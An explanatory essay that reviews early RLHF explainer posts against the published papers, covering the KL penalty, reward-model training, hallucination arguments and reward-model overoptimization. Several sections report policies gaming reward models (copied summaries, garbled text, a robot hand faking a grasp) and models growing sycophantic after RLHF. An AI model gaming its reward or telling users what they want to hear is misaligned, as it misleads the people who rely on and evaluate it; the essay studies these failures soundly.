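- E means the average over many examples.
- x is a prompt from the set reserved for reinforcement learning, and y is an answer that the policy writes to it.
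- RM(x, y) is the reward model's score. This is r_θ again, but θ no longer changes.
- LLM_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y after prompt x. Training now adjusts the policy's parameters, which Huyen calls φ.
- LLM_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the frozen SFT model gives to the same answer.
- β sets the strength of the KL penalty.
- x_pretrain is a passage of the text used to train the base model, and LLM_RL(x_pretrain) is the probability that the policy gives to it.
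- γ sets how much that last term counts.

Huyen leaves β and γ as letters. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8.

Whether a nonsense answer beats a normal one can depend on the choice of β. In an invented example, the reward model scores a normal answer 1.2, and that answer has a log probability ratio of 4. The reward model wrongly scores a nonsense answer 3.0, and that answer has a log probability ratio of 25.

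| Answer | Score | Log-ratio | Reward at β = 0.1 | Reward at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.2 | 4 | 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 | 1.2 − 0.08 = 1.12 |
| Nonsense | 3.0 | 25 | 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 |

The normal answer wins at 0.1, and the nonsense wins easily at 0.02. The two are level when β is about 0.086.

A log-ratio of 25 means the policy is about 72 billion times as likely as the SFT model to write that answer. This is less extreme than it looks, because the ratio multiplies across the tokens. In a 50-token answer, the policy only has to make each token about 1.65 times as likely as the SFT model does.

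The penalty also starts at zero, because the policy begins as a copy of the SFT model and the log-ratio is zero for every answer. If the policy wrote the nonsense then, it would receive the full score of 3.0. The main protection at that point is that the policy almost never writes it. If it does, PPO makes the answer more likely, and the penalty grows as the policy drifts away from the SFT model. With a small β, the policy can drift far before the penalty outweighs the false score.

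These scores are made up, and β has to suit the scale of the real ones, so OpenAI's β of 0.02 does not mean that InstructGPT rewarded nonsense. But a reader cannot tell from Huyen's formula alone how much protection the penalty gives. Anthropic's gave very little. Bai and colleagues set the equivalent of β to 0.001, and their KL divergence was typically below 100, so the deduction was usually less than 0.1. They thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The explainers presented it as the standard guard against a policy that exploits the reward model. Researchers had already measured such exploitation by the end of 2022.

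The last term, with γ, rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. OpenAI added it to reduce the drop in benchmark scores that followed RLHF. OpenAI drew passages at random from GPT-3's training data and used eight for every answer the policy wrote in training, about two million passages in total.

Huyen describes this correctly, but the two posts from December 2022 do not. Hugging Face writes that the extra gradients, the calculated changes to the model's parameters, came "from the human annotation set". AssemblyAI says OpenAI mixed the gradients of the SFT model with those of the PPO model. Both versions would mislead a student about why the term works. More training on labelers' answers would reinforce what SFT had already taught. OpenAI went back to the pretraining text because it wanted to preserve abilities the model had before SFT.

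### Where Elo comes in

Hugging Face's post says that people can compare the outputs of two models in "head-to-head matchups", and that an Elo system can then rank the models and outputs. Elo is the rating system used in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The post adds that these ranking methods "are normalized into a scalar reward signal for training".

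At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs of answers and used the pairs directly in the reward model's loss. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues also trained directly on pairs. A reader would reasonably conclude instead that developers first work out an Elo rating for each answer and then train the reward model to reproduce the ratings, which neither company did.

Anthropic did use Elo, but to compare whole models. A worker chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn. Each choice counted as a win for one model, and Anthropic then found the ratings that best explained the number of wins. It used these ratings to test finished or partly trained models, not as the reward in training. Hugging Face's post describes this use correctly further down, where it says that Anthropic included successive versions of the policy in its Elo rankings.

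Rating individual answers would also work badly, because a chess-style rating becomes reliable over many games against many opponents. In InstructGPT's data, a single labeler compared each answer with three to eight others, and in Anthropic's data each answer was usually compared with only one.

Hugging Face's mistake is understandable, because Elo and Bradley–Terry use the same mathematics on different scales. One point of reward-model score equals about 174 Elo points, so a lead of 0.8 in score is about 139 in Elo, and either lead means a 69% chance of winning. Christiano and colleagues made the comparison with chess in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), their work on Atari games, and DeepMind called Sparrow's reward models "Bradley-Terry (Elo) models". Elo is a fine analogy for what the scores mean, but as a description of the steps it would mislead a student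 who wanted to build a reward model.

### One answer in, one score out

AssemblyAI's post makes a more basic error in saying that the reward model takes several of the SFT model's answers at once and ranks them. InstructGPT's reward model takes one prompt and one answer and returns one number. Developers can get a ranking by scoring several answers separately and sorting them by score.

This would mislead a student, because the policy writes one answer and PPO needs a score for it, so PPO could not work with a model that only ranked groups. Ramponi, who wrote the post, describes the reward model correctly elsewhere, where it scores the SFT model's outputs, and again in his account of PPO. A careful reader would notice the contradiction but might not know which version to believe.

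His explanation of PPO has a similar problem. He writes that the update compares the current policy's action with "the action that would have been taken by the previous policy". PPO actually compares the probabilities that the two versions of the policy give to the same action. Hugging Face's figure for the KL penalty could cause the same confusion.

Huyen's advice on choosing a reward model is also doubtful. She writes that starting from the SFT model seems to give the best results, and that the reward model should be at least as powerful as the model it judges. Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, even the largest. They started it from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, and found similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or an SFT model.

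InstructGPT used a small reward model for practical reasons. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it made PPO need much more compute. Huyen's intuition still has some support, since Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder for a policy to exploit. That finding is a reason to prefer a large reward model when a developer has enough compute, but InstructGPT shows that a large one is not required.

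### What 73% agreement means

Huyen explains the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers by saying that if OpenAI asked ten people to rank two answers, seven would give the same ranking. This confuses the chance that two labelers agree, which is what the 73% measures, with the share of labelers who side with the majority.

Suppose each labeler independently picks the more popular of two answers with probability p. Two labelers agree if both pick it or neither does, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 73% gives p ≈ 0.84, so about eight people in ten would give the same ranking. If only seven in ten did, two labelers would agree 58% of the time.

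This calculation unrealistically assumes that every pair of answers is equally hard to judge. At the other extreme, labelers might be unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Agreement would again be 73%, but so would the average share of labelers preferring the more popular answer. The true share is between 73% and 84%, and Huyen's figure matches only the bottom of that range.

The difference affects how good InstructGPT's reward models look. They were about 72% accurate, but a model that always picked the more popular answer could be right up to 84% of the time, so OpenAI's models may have fallen well short of that. A student who believes that only seven in ten people share the majority view would think 72% is as good as a reward model can get.

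### How much data InstructGPT used

Huyen says that OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on 50,000 prompts, which at 6 to 36 pairs each makes 300,000 to 1.8 million examples. Ouyang and colleagues list 33,207 prompts for training and 17,887 for validation, which means checking the model on data it has not learned from. These total 51,094, so Huyen seems to have combined them. The training prompts alone give about 199,000 to 1.2 million pairs, before OpenAI dropped the ties. AssemblyAI's post says 30,000 to 40,000 prompts, which is closer to the training figure.

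The larger figure does little harm to a reader who only wants a sense of scale. Describing every pair as a separate training example is more likely to cause problems, because the 36 pairs from one ranking all reuse the same nine answers. When the OpenAI researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, learning the particular examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. This also saved computation, because the model processed each of the nine answers once instead of running 36 separate comparisons. Huyen's formula, which omits the averaging, is correct for a single pair, but a programmer who built a training set from it could run into the same overfitting.

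The posts contain several smaller errors about size that would not change anyone's understanding of the method.

| Post | Statement | What the developers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Huyen | InstructGPT's SFT data had about 14,500 pairs | 12,725 for training and 1,653 for validation |
| Hugging Face | InstructGPT used a smaller version of GPT-3 | Three sizes, the largest being the full 175 billion parameters |
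| Hugging Face | Anthropic's models started at 10 billion parameters | They started at 13 million |
| Hugging Face | Most uses of RLHF needed about 50,000 labeled preferences | About 162,000 comparisons at Anthropic, and more for InstructGPT |

Hugging Face's post contradicts itself on two of these, giving the correct 175 billion for InstructGPT and "10 million" for Anthropic in other paragraphs.

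One of Huyen's remarks about size is a more serious problem. She writes that developers can do SFT on a pretrained model or train from scratch, then begins her next point with "In fact" and cites the success of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model. That suggests OpenAI trained the small model from scratch, but all three sizes started from pretrained GPT-3 models. A student could conclude that about 13,000 examples are enough to teach a model language.

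### What ChatGPT started from, and whether it was first

In AssemblyAI's post, Ramponi guesses that ChatGPT started from text-davinci-003, which he describes as a GPT-3 model fine-tuned mostly on programming code. He finds it interesting that the developers chose a "code model" as the basis for a general chatbot.

The description does not fit text-davinci-003, which was itself an RLHF model, trained with PPO against a reward model, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*. Scale AI was well placed to know because it was one of the two companies through which OpenAI had hired InstructGPT's labelers. If ChatGPT had started from text-davinci-003, OpenAI would have applied the three steps to a model that had already been through them. OpenAI had said only that the starting model belonged to its GPT-3.5 series. Ramponi marks his guess with the word "presumably",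 but he makes the observation about code models that follows without qualification. The error would mislead a student about ChatGPT's history and confuse them about what a base model is.

The post also says that ChatGPT was the first model put into production with RLHF, but OpenAI had already done this with InstructGPT. On 27 January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. It said in the announcement that it had trained them with RLHF.

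OpenAI's later index of its models complicates the announcement, because it lists text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as trained with supervised learning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale AI also describes text-davinci-002 as supervised and text-davinci-003 as a "true" RLHF model. Text-davinci-003 may therefore have been the first model trained with PPO that paying customers could use. It came out a few days before ChatGPT, so AssemblyAI's claim is wrong in either case, though perhaps only by days. The mistake doesn't matter to someone learning how RLHF works.

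## Why did the posts say reinforcement learning was needed, and were they right?

SFT already produces a model that answers questions, and it takes far less computing power than PPO. Ouyang and colleagues used about twelve times as much to train the largest InstructGPT model as to train an SFT model of the same size. Huyen wrote that RLHF performs much better than SFT alone, but that she had not seen a "foolproof" argument for it. In a side note, she gave three possible reasons from Goldberg: many different answers can be good, demonstrations never show bad answers, and imitation may teach a model to state facts it hasn't learned.

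### Many good answers and no bad ones

Huyen illustrates the diversity argument with the question "what's an example of a language?" If the labeler wrote "Spanish", SFT treats the model's answer "Java" as a mistake, although it is just as good. A reward model could score both highly. Goldberg finds the argument intuitive but not very convincing, because SFT works well in practice.

SFT also handles variety better than the example suggests. If half the labelers write "Spanish" and half write "Java", the best-fitting model gives each answer a probability of about one half. Reinforcement learning can reward different good answers during training, but PPO pushes the policy towards whichever scores higher, and only the KL penalty holds it back. Robert Kirk and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024) that RLHF models gave much less varied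 answers to the same prompt than SFT models did. Ramponi had already warned in 2023 that RLHF narrows the range of what a model writes.

The argument from negative feedback has held up better. Goldberg draws on learning theory to argue that a teacher who leaves out important examples can mislead a student who only watches, but a student who can propose answers and hear that they are wrong will eventually find the mistake. In Interconnects, Lambert gives a practical example. For a harmful request, developers can mark a polite refusal as the preferred answer and any compliant answer as the rejected one, a contrast that is hard to express in SFT.

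This is a good reason to collect comparisons, but developers can use comparisons without reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization, published in the same month as Huyen's post, trains the language model directly on the winning and losing answers, with no reward model.

### How imitation could teach a model to make things up

Goldberg's main argument is about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented information as fact. It comes from a lecture that John Schulman, the lead developer of ChatGPT, gave at Berkeley on 19 April 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*).

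Goldberg distinguishes three uses of a chatbot: working on a text the user supplies, answering questions from the model's own knowledge, and creative writing. His argument applies only to questions that call on the model's own knowledge. Here, "knowledge" means facts that the model picked up in pretraining and can reproduce. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers want the model to answer from what it knows, but they can't see what it knows.
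2. Some demonstrations contain facts the model already has. Training on these teaches it to recall facts when asked, which is what developers want.
3. Other demonstrations contain facts the model lacks. It may simply memorise them, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions.
4. If the model generalises from those demonstrations instead, it learns to give a confident answer whether or not it has the fact. Generalising is the purpose of SFT, so successful training makes this worse.
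5. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives scores for them. Made-up answers are usually wrong, so they score badly in the long run, and the model learns to rely on what it knows or to decline to answer.

The AI news site The Decoder reported Schulman's examples. If a model's pretraining text covered Star Wars, training it to answer "Sci-Fi" to the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" can teach it to give facts it has learned. If that text never mentioned the Han Solo film, training the model to answer "Solo" when asked the film's name teaches it to guess. Conversely, if a labeler writes "I don't know" for a fact the model has learned, the model learns to withhold it.

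Leo Gao of OpenAI had made a related argument in December 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. People act on things they have seen or looked up, but a model copying them has only the text. It has to guess the missing information, and it copies the confidence of someone who had it.

Schulman and Goldberg did not think reinforcement learning was enough on its own. A model that never writes "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so Goldberg suggested teaching the phrase with SFT first. Schulman similarly proposed using demonstrations to teach the model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. His plan requires the model to have some internal sign of whether it knows a fact. Schulman thought models had one, at least for simple questions, which Huyen called "a big claim".

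### Can the reward model recognise a made-up answer?

Goldberg wrote that his argument "provably holds", but step 5 depends on the scores, and made-up answers score badly only if the scorer can recognise them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reward model gives 2.0 to a plausible answer, −1.0 to one it detects as made up, and 0.5 to "I don't know". If it detects a fraction q of made-up answers, the average score for making something up is 2(1 − q) − q, or 2 − 3q. This is more than 0.5 whenever q is below one half. In that case, more PPO training will teach the policy to make things up more reliably.

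The reward model learns from labelers, who often can't check facts. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that developers collect at most a subset of preference data with fact-checking, and that he and other labelers relied on "gut intuitions" about facts such as the date of an event. According to The Decoder, Schulman also warned in his lecture that RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". He added that labelers may lack the information to verify a statement, and that long answers usually mix correct and incorrect material, as when a hundred lines of code contain one error. According to Huyen, Schulman also wanted a reward function that punished a model more for making things up, since comparisons don't record how serious an error is.

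InstructGPT learned to express doubt, but not when doubt was appropriate. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories from "experts", then added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to favour answers that admit uncertainty, and suspected that the reward model had picked up the labelers' preference for hedging.

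Goldberg also proposed a scorer that would avoid much of this problem. Developers would keep the labelers' written answers, let the model write its own, and use another model to check whether the two match in meaning. This scorer can catch an invented film title because it has the correct title for comparison. But this is no longer RLHF as the explainers taught it, because people don't compare the model's answers with one another. Goldberg's argument supports reinforcement learning with a reliable check on facts, which the preference data used for ChatGPT did not provide.

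### InstructGPT's hallucination results

Huyen and Ramponi both reprint a chart from the InstructGPT paper that seems to contradict Schulman. The RLHF models made things up more often than the SFT models, yet labelers preferred the RLHF models. OpenAI published the figures, averaged over three model sizes, in its January 2022 announcement.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
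| Answers with made-up information, closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Ouyang and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 21% for InstructGPT, not 17.2%. Either figure is about half of GPT-3's rate and more than twice SFT's. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time.

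The hallucination test covered only closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where everything in the answer should come from text in the prompt. Labelers marked yes or no for whether the answer contained anything else. Summarising, answering questions about a supplied text and extracting information together made up under 9% of the customer prompts that OpenAI categorised.

These tasks are also of the kind that Goldberg excluded from his argument. When the prompt contains the facts, a labeler can write a demonstration without using knowledge the model lacks, so his argument gives no reason to expect SFT to do badly, and the 7.8% figure doesn't refute it. Huyen presented the result as evidence against the idea that RLHF helps with hallucination, without distinguishing these tasks from the ones Goldberg's argument covers.

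TruthfulQA is closer to the questions Goldberg had in mind. It has 817 short questions, many of them about popular myths, such as "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" In one version of the test, the largest SFT model gave answers that were both true and informative 27.1% of the time, compared with 68.9% for InstructGPT. False answers fell from 48.5% to 28.8%. These results support Schulman's argument, and neither post mentions them. But knowing that a myth is false is different from recognising that one doesn't know something, and the benchmark has other weaknesses. Ramponi points out that GPT-4chan, a model fine-tuned on extreme and unmoderated forum posts, also improved its TruthfulQA score.

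The hallucination result has several possible causes besides reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness when comparing answers for training, then reversed that priority for the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned from comparisons in which labelers could prefer a helpful answer with an invented detail. The SFT model may also have written shorter summaries, which leave less room for invented details. The researchers suspected it of giving very short answers in a test of toxic language.

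OpenAI also started PPO from a different model than the SFT model in the chart. The SFT model in the chart had made 16 passes over the demonstrations, while PPO's starting model had made only two, with some pretraining text mixed in. The chart therefore can't show how much PPO itself changed the hallucination rate. Huyen's statement that RLHF "actually made hallucination worse" fairly describes the chart but is too strong as a causal claim. Ramponi went further and wrote that RLHF "often" worsens hallucinations, citing only this result.

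### The missing control and LIMA

The 73.4% preference for InstructGPT may partly reflect extra human work, because InstructGPT was trained on the labelers' rankings as well as their demonstrations, while the SFT model had only the demonstrations. Ramponi made this objection to published work on RLHF in general, saying it lacked proper comparisons with a model fine-tuned on demonstrations that took a similar amount of human work.

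He described LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", as a first step towards such a test. To make LIMA, Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, in 2023 on only 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning. They showed people pairs of answers to 300 new prompts, one from LIMA and one from another model. People judged LIMA's answer to be at least as good 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

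Ramponi called this "remarkable" and suggested that the quality of demonstrations might matter far more than their number. He didn't give the percentages, which also mean that people preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. More importantly, LIMA's rivals used different base models and data as well as RLHF. To isolate the effect of RLHF, the researchers would have needed to apply it to the same LLaMA model and match the hours of human work. LIMA showed that a small set of good demonstrations can produce a popular chatbot, but not how much better RLHF could have made it. Its main test also measured preference, and labelers had preferred InstructGPT despite its higher hallucination rate.

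In his textbook, Lambert criticises LIMA for the lesson it leaves with casual readers. LIMA proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches format and style. Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal and raise its scores on chat benchmarks. But he writes that those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks, which is why Meta wouldn't train its own chat models on LIMA's data alone. He adds that many early papers presented SFT as a cheap substitute for RLHF, and that later work repeatedly found RLHF and related methods hard to do without. Lambert trains such models himself, but his judgement isn't the equal-hours comparison that Ramponi asked for.

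### What later research found

Kirk and colleagues found a benefit of RLHF that doesn't follow directly from Goldberg's three reasons. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, and ran a similar experiment with general instructions. RLHF models performed better than SFT models on unfamiliar inputs, especially those that differed a lot from the training data, but their outputs were less varied, as described above.

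Tianzhe Chu and colleagues reported a similar contrast in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). One of their tasks was a card game in which a model must combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved the model's play under the new rules, while SFT made it worse. The model still needed some SFT first to produce answers in a usable format. A program could check every answer, so the result is evidence for reinforcement learning with exact scores and doesn't necessarily apply to RLHF.

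Lambert now attributes RLHF's advantage to scoring the whole response, which teaches the model what makes one answer better than another and which kinds to avoid. SFT teaches it to predict each next token in a specific answer. He says that RLHF generalises far better across domains and mainly affects style, such as by turning a correct but blunt reply into a warm and well-organised one. He held a similar view in 2023, when he called RLHF "style transfer" in Interconnects and wrote that it did not perform subtle fact correction. He suspected that people credited it with reducing hallucinations because labelers easily catch repeated phrases and odd formatting, which people also loosely call hallucinations.

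Research on hallucination has supported Goldberg's account of what goes wrong in SFT. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers from another model that could look things up. These answers were more accurate than the first model's own, but training on them made it less accurate. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that some invented details came from words the model had copied from its fine-tuning data. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions resembled the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data.

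The same research weakens Goldberg's claim that "we must use RL". If a model copies the way its training data treats unfamiliar questions, developers can label those examples "I don't know" and use SFT. Lin and colleagues also reduced hallucination by fine-tuning a model on the most accurate of its own answers. Reinforcement learning could cause the same harm as SFT. When they rewarded a model for preferring looked-up answers to its own, it hallucinated much more. Hallucination in these experiments depended on whether the training called for facts the model lacked. Goldberg counted any method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, which could include choosing a model's most accurate answers. On that definition he is closer to being right, but his argument then gives no particular reason to use PPO or a reward model trained on preferences.

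More recent work has concentrated on how answers are scored. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala presents theoretical work with Adam Kalai of OpenAI and others. They argue that later training makes hallucination worse when it penalises "I don't know" as much as an error, since a guess then can't score worse than admitting uncertainty. They propose giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error scores −k and the model has a probability p of being right, a guess scores p − k(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k), so guessing is worthwhile above 50% confidence if the penalty is 1, and above 75% if it is 3.

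Goldberg had sketched almost the same scheme in 2023, with high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors. He warned that it was "not easy to get right", since a model might learn to abstain too often. *TruthRL*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, uses a version of the scheme that rewards correct answers, penalises false ones and accepts "I don't know". It reduced wrong answers on several question-answering benchmarks. Those benchmarks have known answers, which are usually missing for the long, open-ended replies that Schulman had found hardest to score.

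## What was already known about how reward models fail?

OpenAI researchers had documented reward-model failures in three papers before Hugging Face published its post in December 2022. In September 2019 they reported that labelers had taught a model a shortcut. In September 2020 they showed that a policy's predicted score could keep rising while people liked its output less. In October 2022 they measured that decline and fitted a formula to it. By May 2023, when Huyen's post appeared, researchers had also published early findings on flattery and overconfidence in models trained with RLHF.

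### Summarisers that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers picked the best of four summaries, and the largest runs used 60,000 of these choices. The resulting policies mostly copied, reproducing whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

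Labelers preferred the copies to human-written summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They slightly preferred an even cruder method, which was to take the first three sentences of the text.

The researchers had two explanations for why labelers preferred copied summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the model before training. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why labelers ranked the copies so far above human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked mainly for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy.

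The fault was in the comparison data, so a better reward model would not have fixed it. It was also hard to detect, because the labelers who judged the finished policies came from the same company as those who supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and printed samples so readers could judge for themselves.

The paper also reports that, without a KL penalty, a policy rewarded for cheerful text wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The scorer was a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. In another run, a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy kept writing fluent English but was now rewarded for text that labelers would rate lowest. Labelers gave the lowest ratings to sexually explicit text, and while the researchers were asleep, the policy soon began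 to write only that.

### Higher scores and worse summaries

For their 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues supervised labelers more closely, answering questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback. The labelers came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time. Even with better labels, it was still unclear how hard a policy could optimise against the reward model before the scores became meaningless.

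The researchers trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked them less, while the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising. Eventually the predictions became anti-correlated with people's actual preferences.

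The paper prints samples from a policy that had been optimised much too far, with a KL divergence of 250. One Reddit user wanted to learn gymnastics, and the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The summary of a tenant's post about a broken fridge included "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended "pls halp". The same misspellings, question marks and swearing recur across the samples. The researchers noted that the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, so overoptimised text can be partly informative, unlike the repeated words in the 2019 example.

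Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward models directly, and found several weaknesses:

- **Length.** When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time. People preferred it 76.4% of the time. (An appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%.)
- **Repetition.** The larger model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time. The smaller model managed 84.6%.
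- **Irrelevant questions.** Adding "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories raised the smaller model's score in about two-thirds of cases. The larger model usually scored the original higher.

In the paper's main result, the policies also wrote longer summaries than the SFT models, and this accounted for about a third of their advantage at the larger model size.

### Gold and proxy reward models

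Tracing the rise and fall of quality in detail takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a model. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the *gold* reward model. Its scores determined which answer was labelled as better in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train *proxy* reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model, which they could use as often as they liked.

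They optimised with PPO and with *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but a larger n still selects more strongly for a high proxy score.

One prompt in the paper was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy scored an answer about a tornado, "a swirling cloud of swirling air", highest, at 0.90, and the gold model scored it −0.34. Among 30,000, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was about potholes, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Gold scores for single prompts are erratic in this way, but the average over many prompts followed a smooth curve, rising at first and then falling as the number of answers grew.

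### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the one it started from. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The average gold reward, counted from zero at the starting policy, fitted this formula:

gold reward = d(α − βd)

Here α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β is how quickly that gain shrinks. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

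Take α = 1 and β = 0.1 as an illustration.

| d | KL divergence | Answers per prompt (n) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 3.16 | 10 | about 60,000 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 2.5 (the peak) |
| 7 | 49 | about 5 × 10²¹ | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

At d = 10, the answers are no better than the starting policy's. The proxy's score would have kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were steadily improving.

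Nobody can sample 200 billion answers to a prompt, so best-of-n would never reach the peak with a reward model this good. With a worse reward model, where β = 0.25, the peak comes much sooner, at d = 2, or about 150 answers. The gain is gone by d = 4, or about 24 million answers.

The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted best:

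gold reward = d(α − β log d)

This curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers warned that the formula probably doesn't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. The values of α and β also differ from those for best-of-n. PPO moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

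Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparison data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same data four times made no difference. A larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

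### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues' result weakens the case for treating the KL penalty as the main safeguard. They ran PPO with penalties of several strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the run early would. At any given distance, it raised only the proxy's score, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other PPO runs.

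On this evidence, a penalty helps if it stops the policy near the peak, but the developer still has to know where the peak is. The researchers cautioned that their finding might be especially sensitive to the training settings. They also noted that PPO's own limit on each update slowed the policy's drift and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they didn't know why.

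### Why quality falls

The paper connects its curves to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Random error in the proxy can explain part of the pattern. If an answer's score is its true quality plus noise, picking the highest-scoring answers selects partly for noise, so quality rises more slowly than the score. But if the noise is well-behaved, quality would never fall.

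The researchers attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparison data. If longer answers are always better in the training data, for example, the proxy learns to score length highly, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where this helps. The researchers added in a footnote that policies writing very long answers when people wanted short ones were "a real issue" in their other InstructGPT experiments.

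Fresh data should help with this kind of failure. If developers divide the same total distance into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gold reward of βd log k, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, which the paper didn't test.

The paper's method leaves out the failure that Ziegler and colleagues found, because the gold model is correct by definition. Real labelers may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that OpenAI trained from human feedback in 2017, which learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. The gold and proxy models were also both GPT-3 models, so they may have shared errors that a person would have noticed. Still, the 2020 experiment found the same rise and fall with real labelers, so the general pattern doesn't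 depend on using a gold model in place of people.

### What appeared in 2023

Two more findings came out between the Hugging Face post and Huyen's. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Base models also did this, and RLHF didn't remove the tendency and sometimes made it worse. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that RLHF had worsened GPT-4's calibration, which is how well its confidence in its answers matches its accuracy.

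The fullest survey came too late for most of the posts. In July 2023, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted the known problems by where they arise:

- **Human feedback.** People miss errors, disagree or approve of misleading answers. In one study the survey cites, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.
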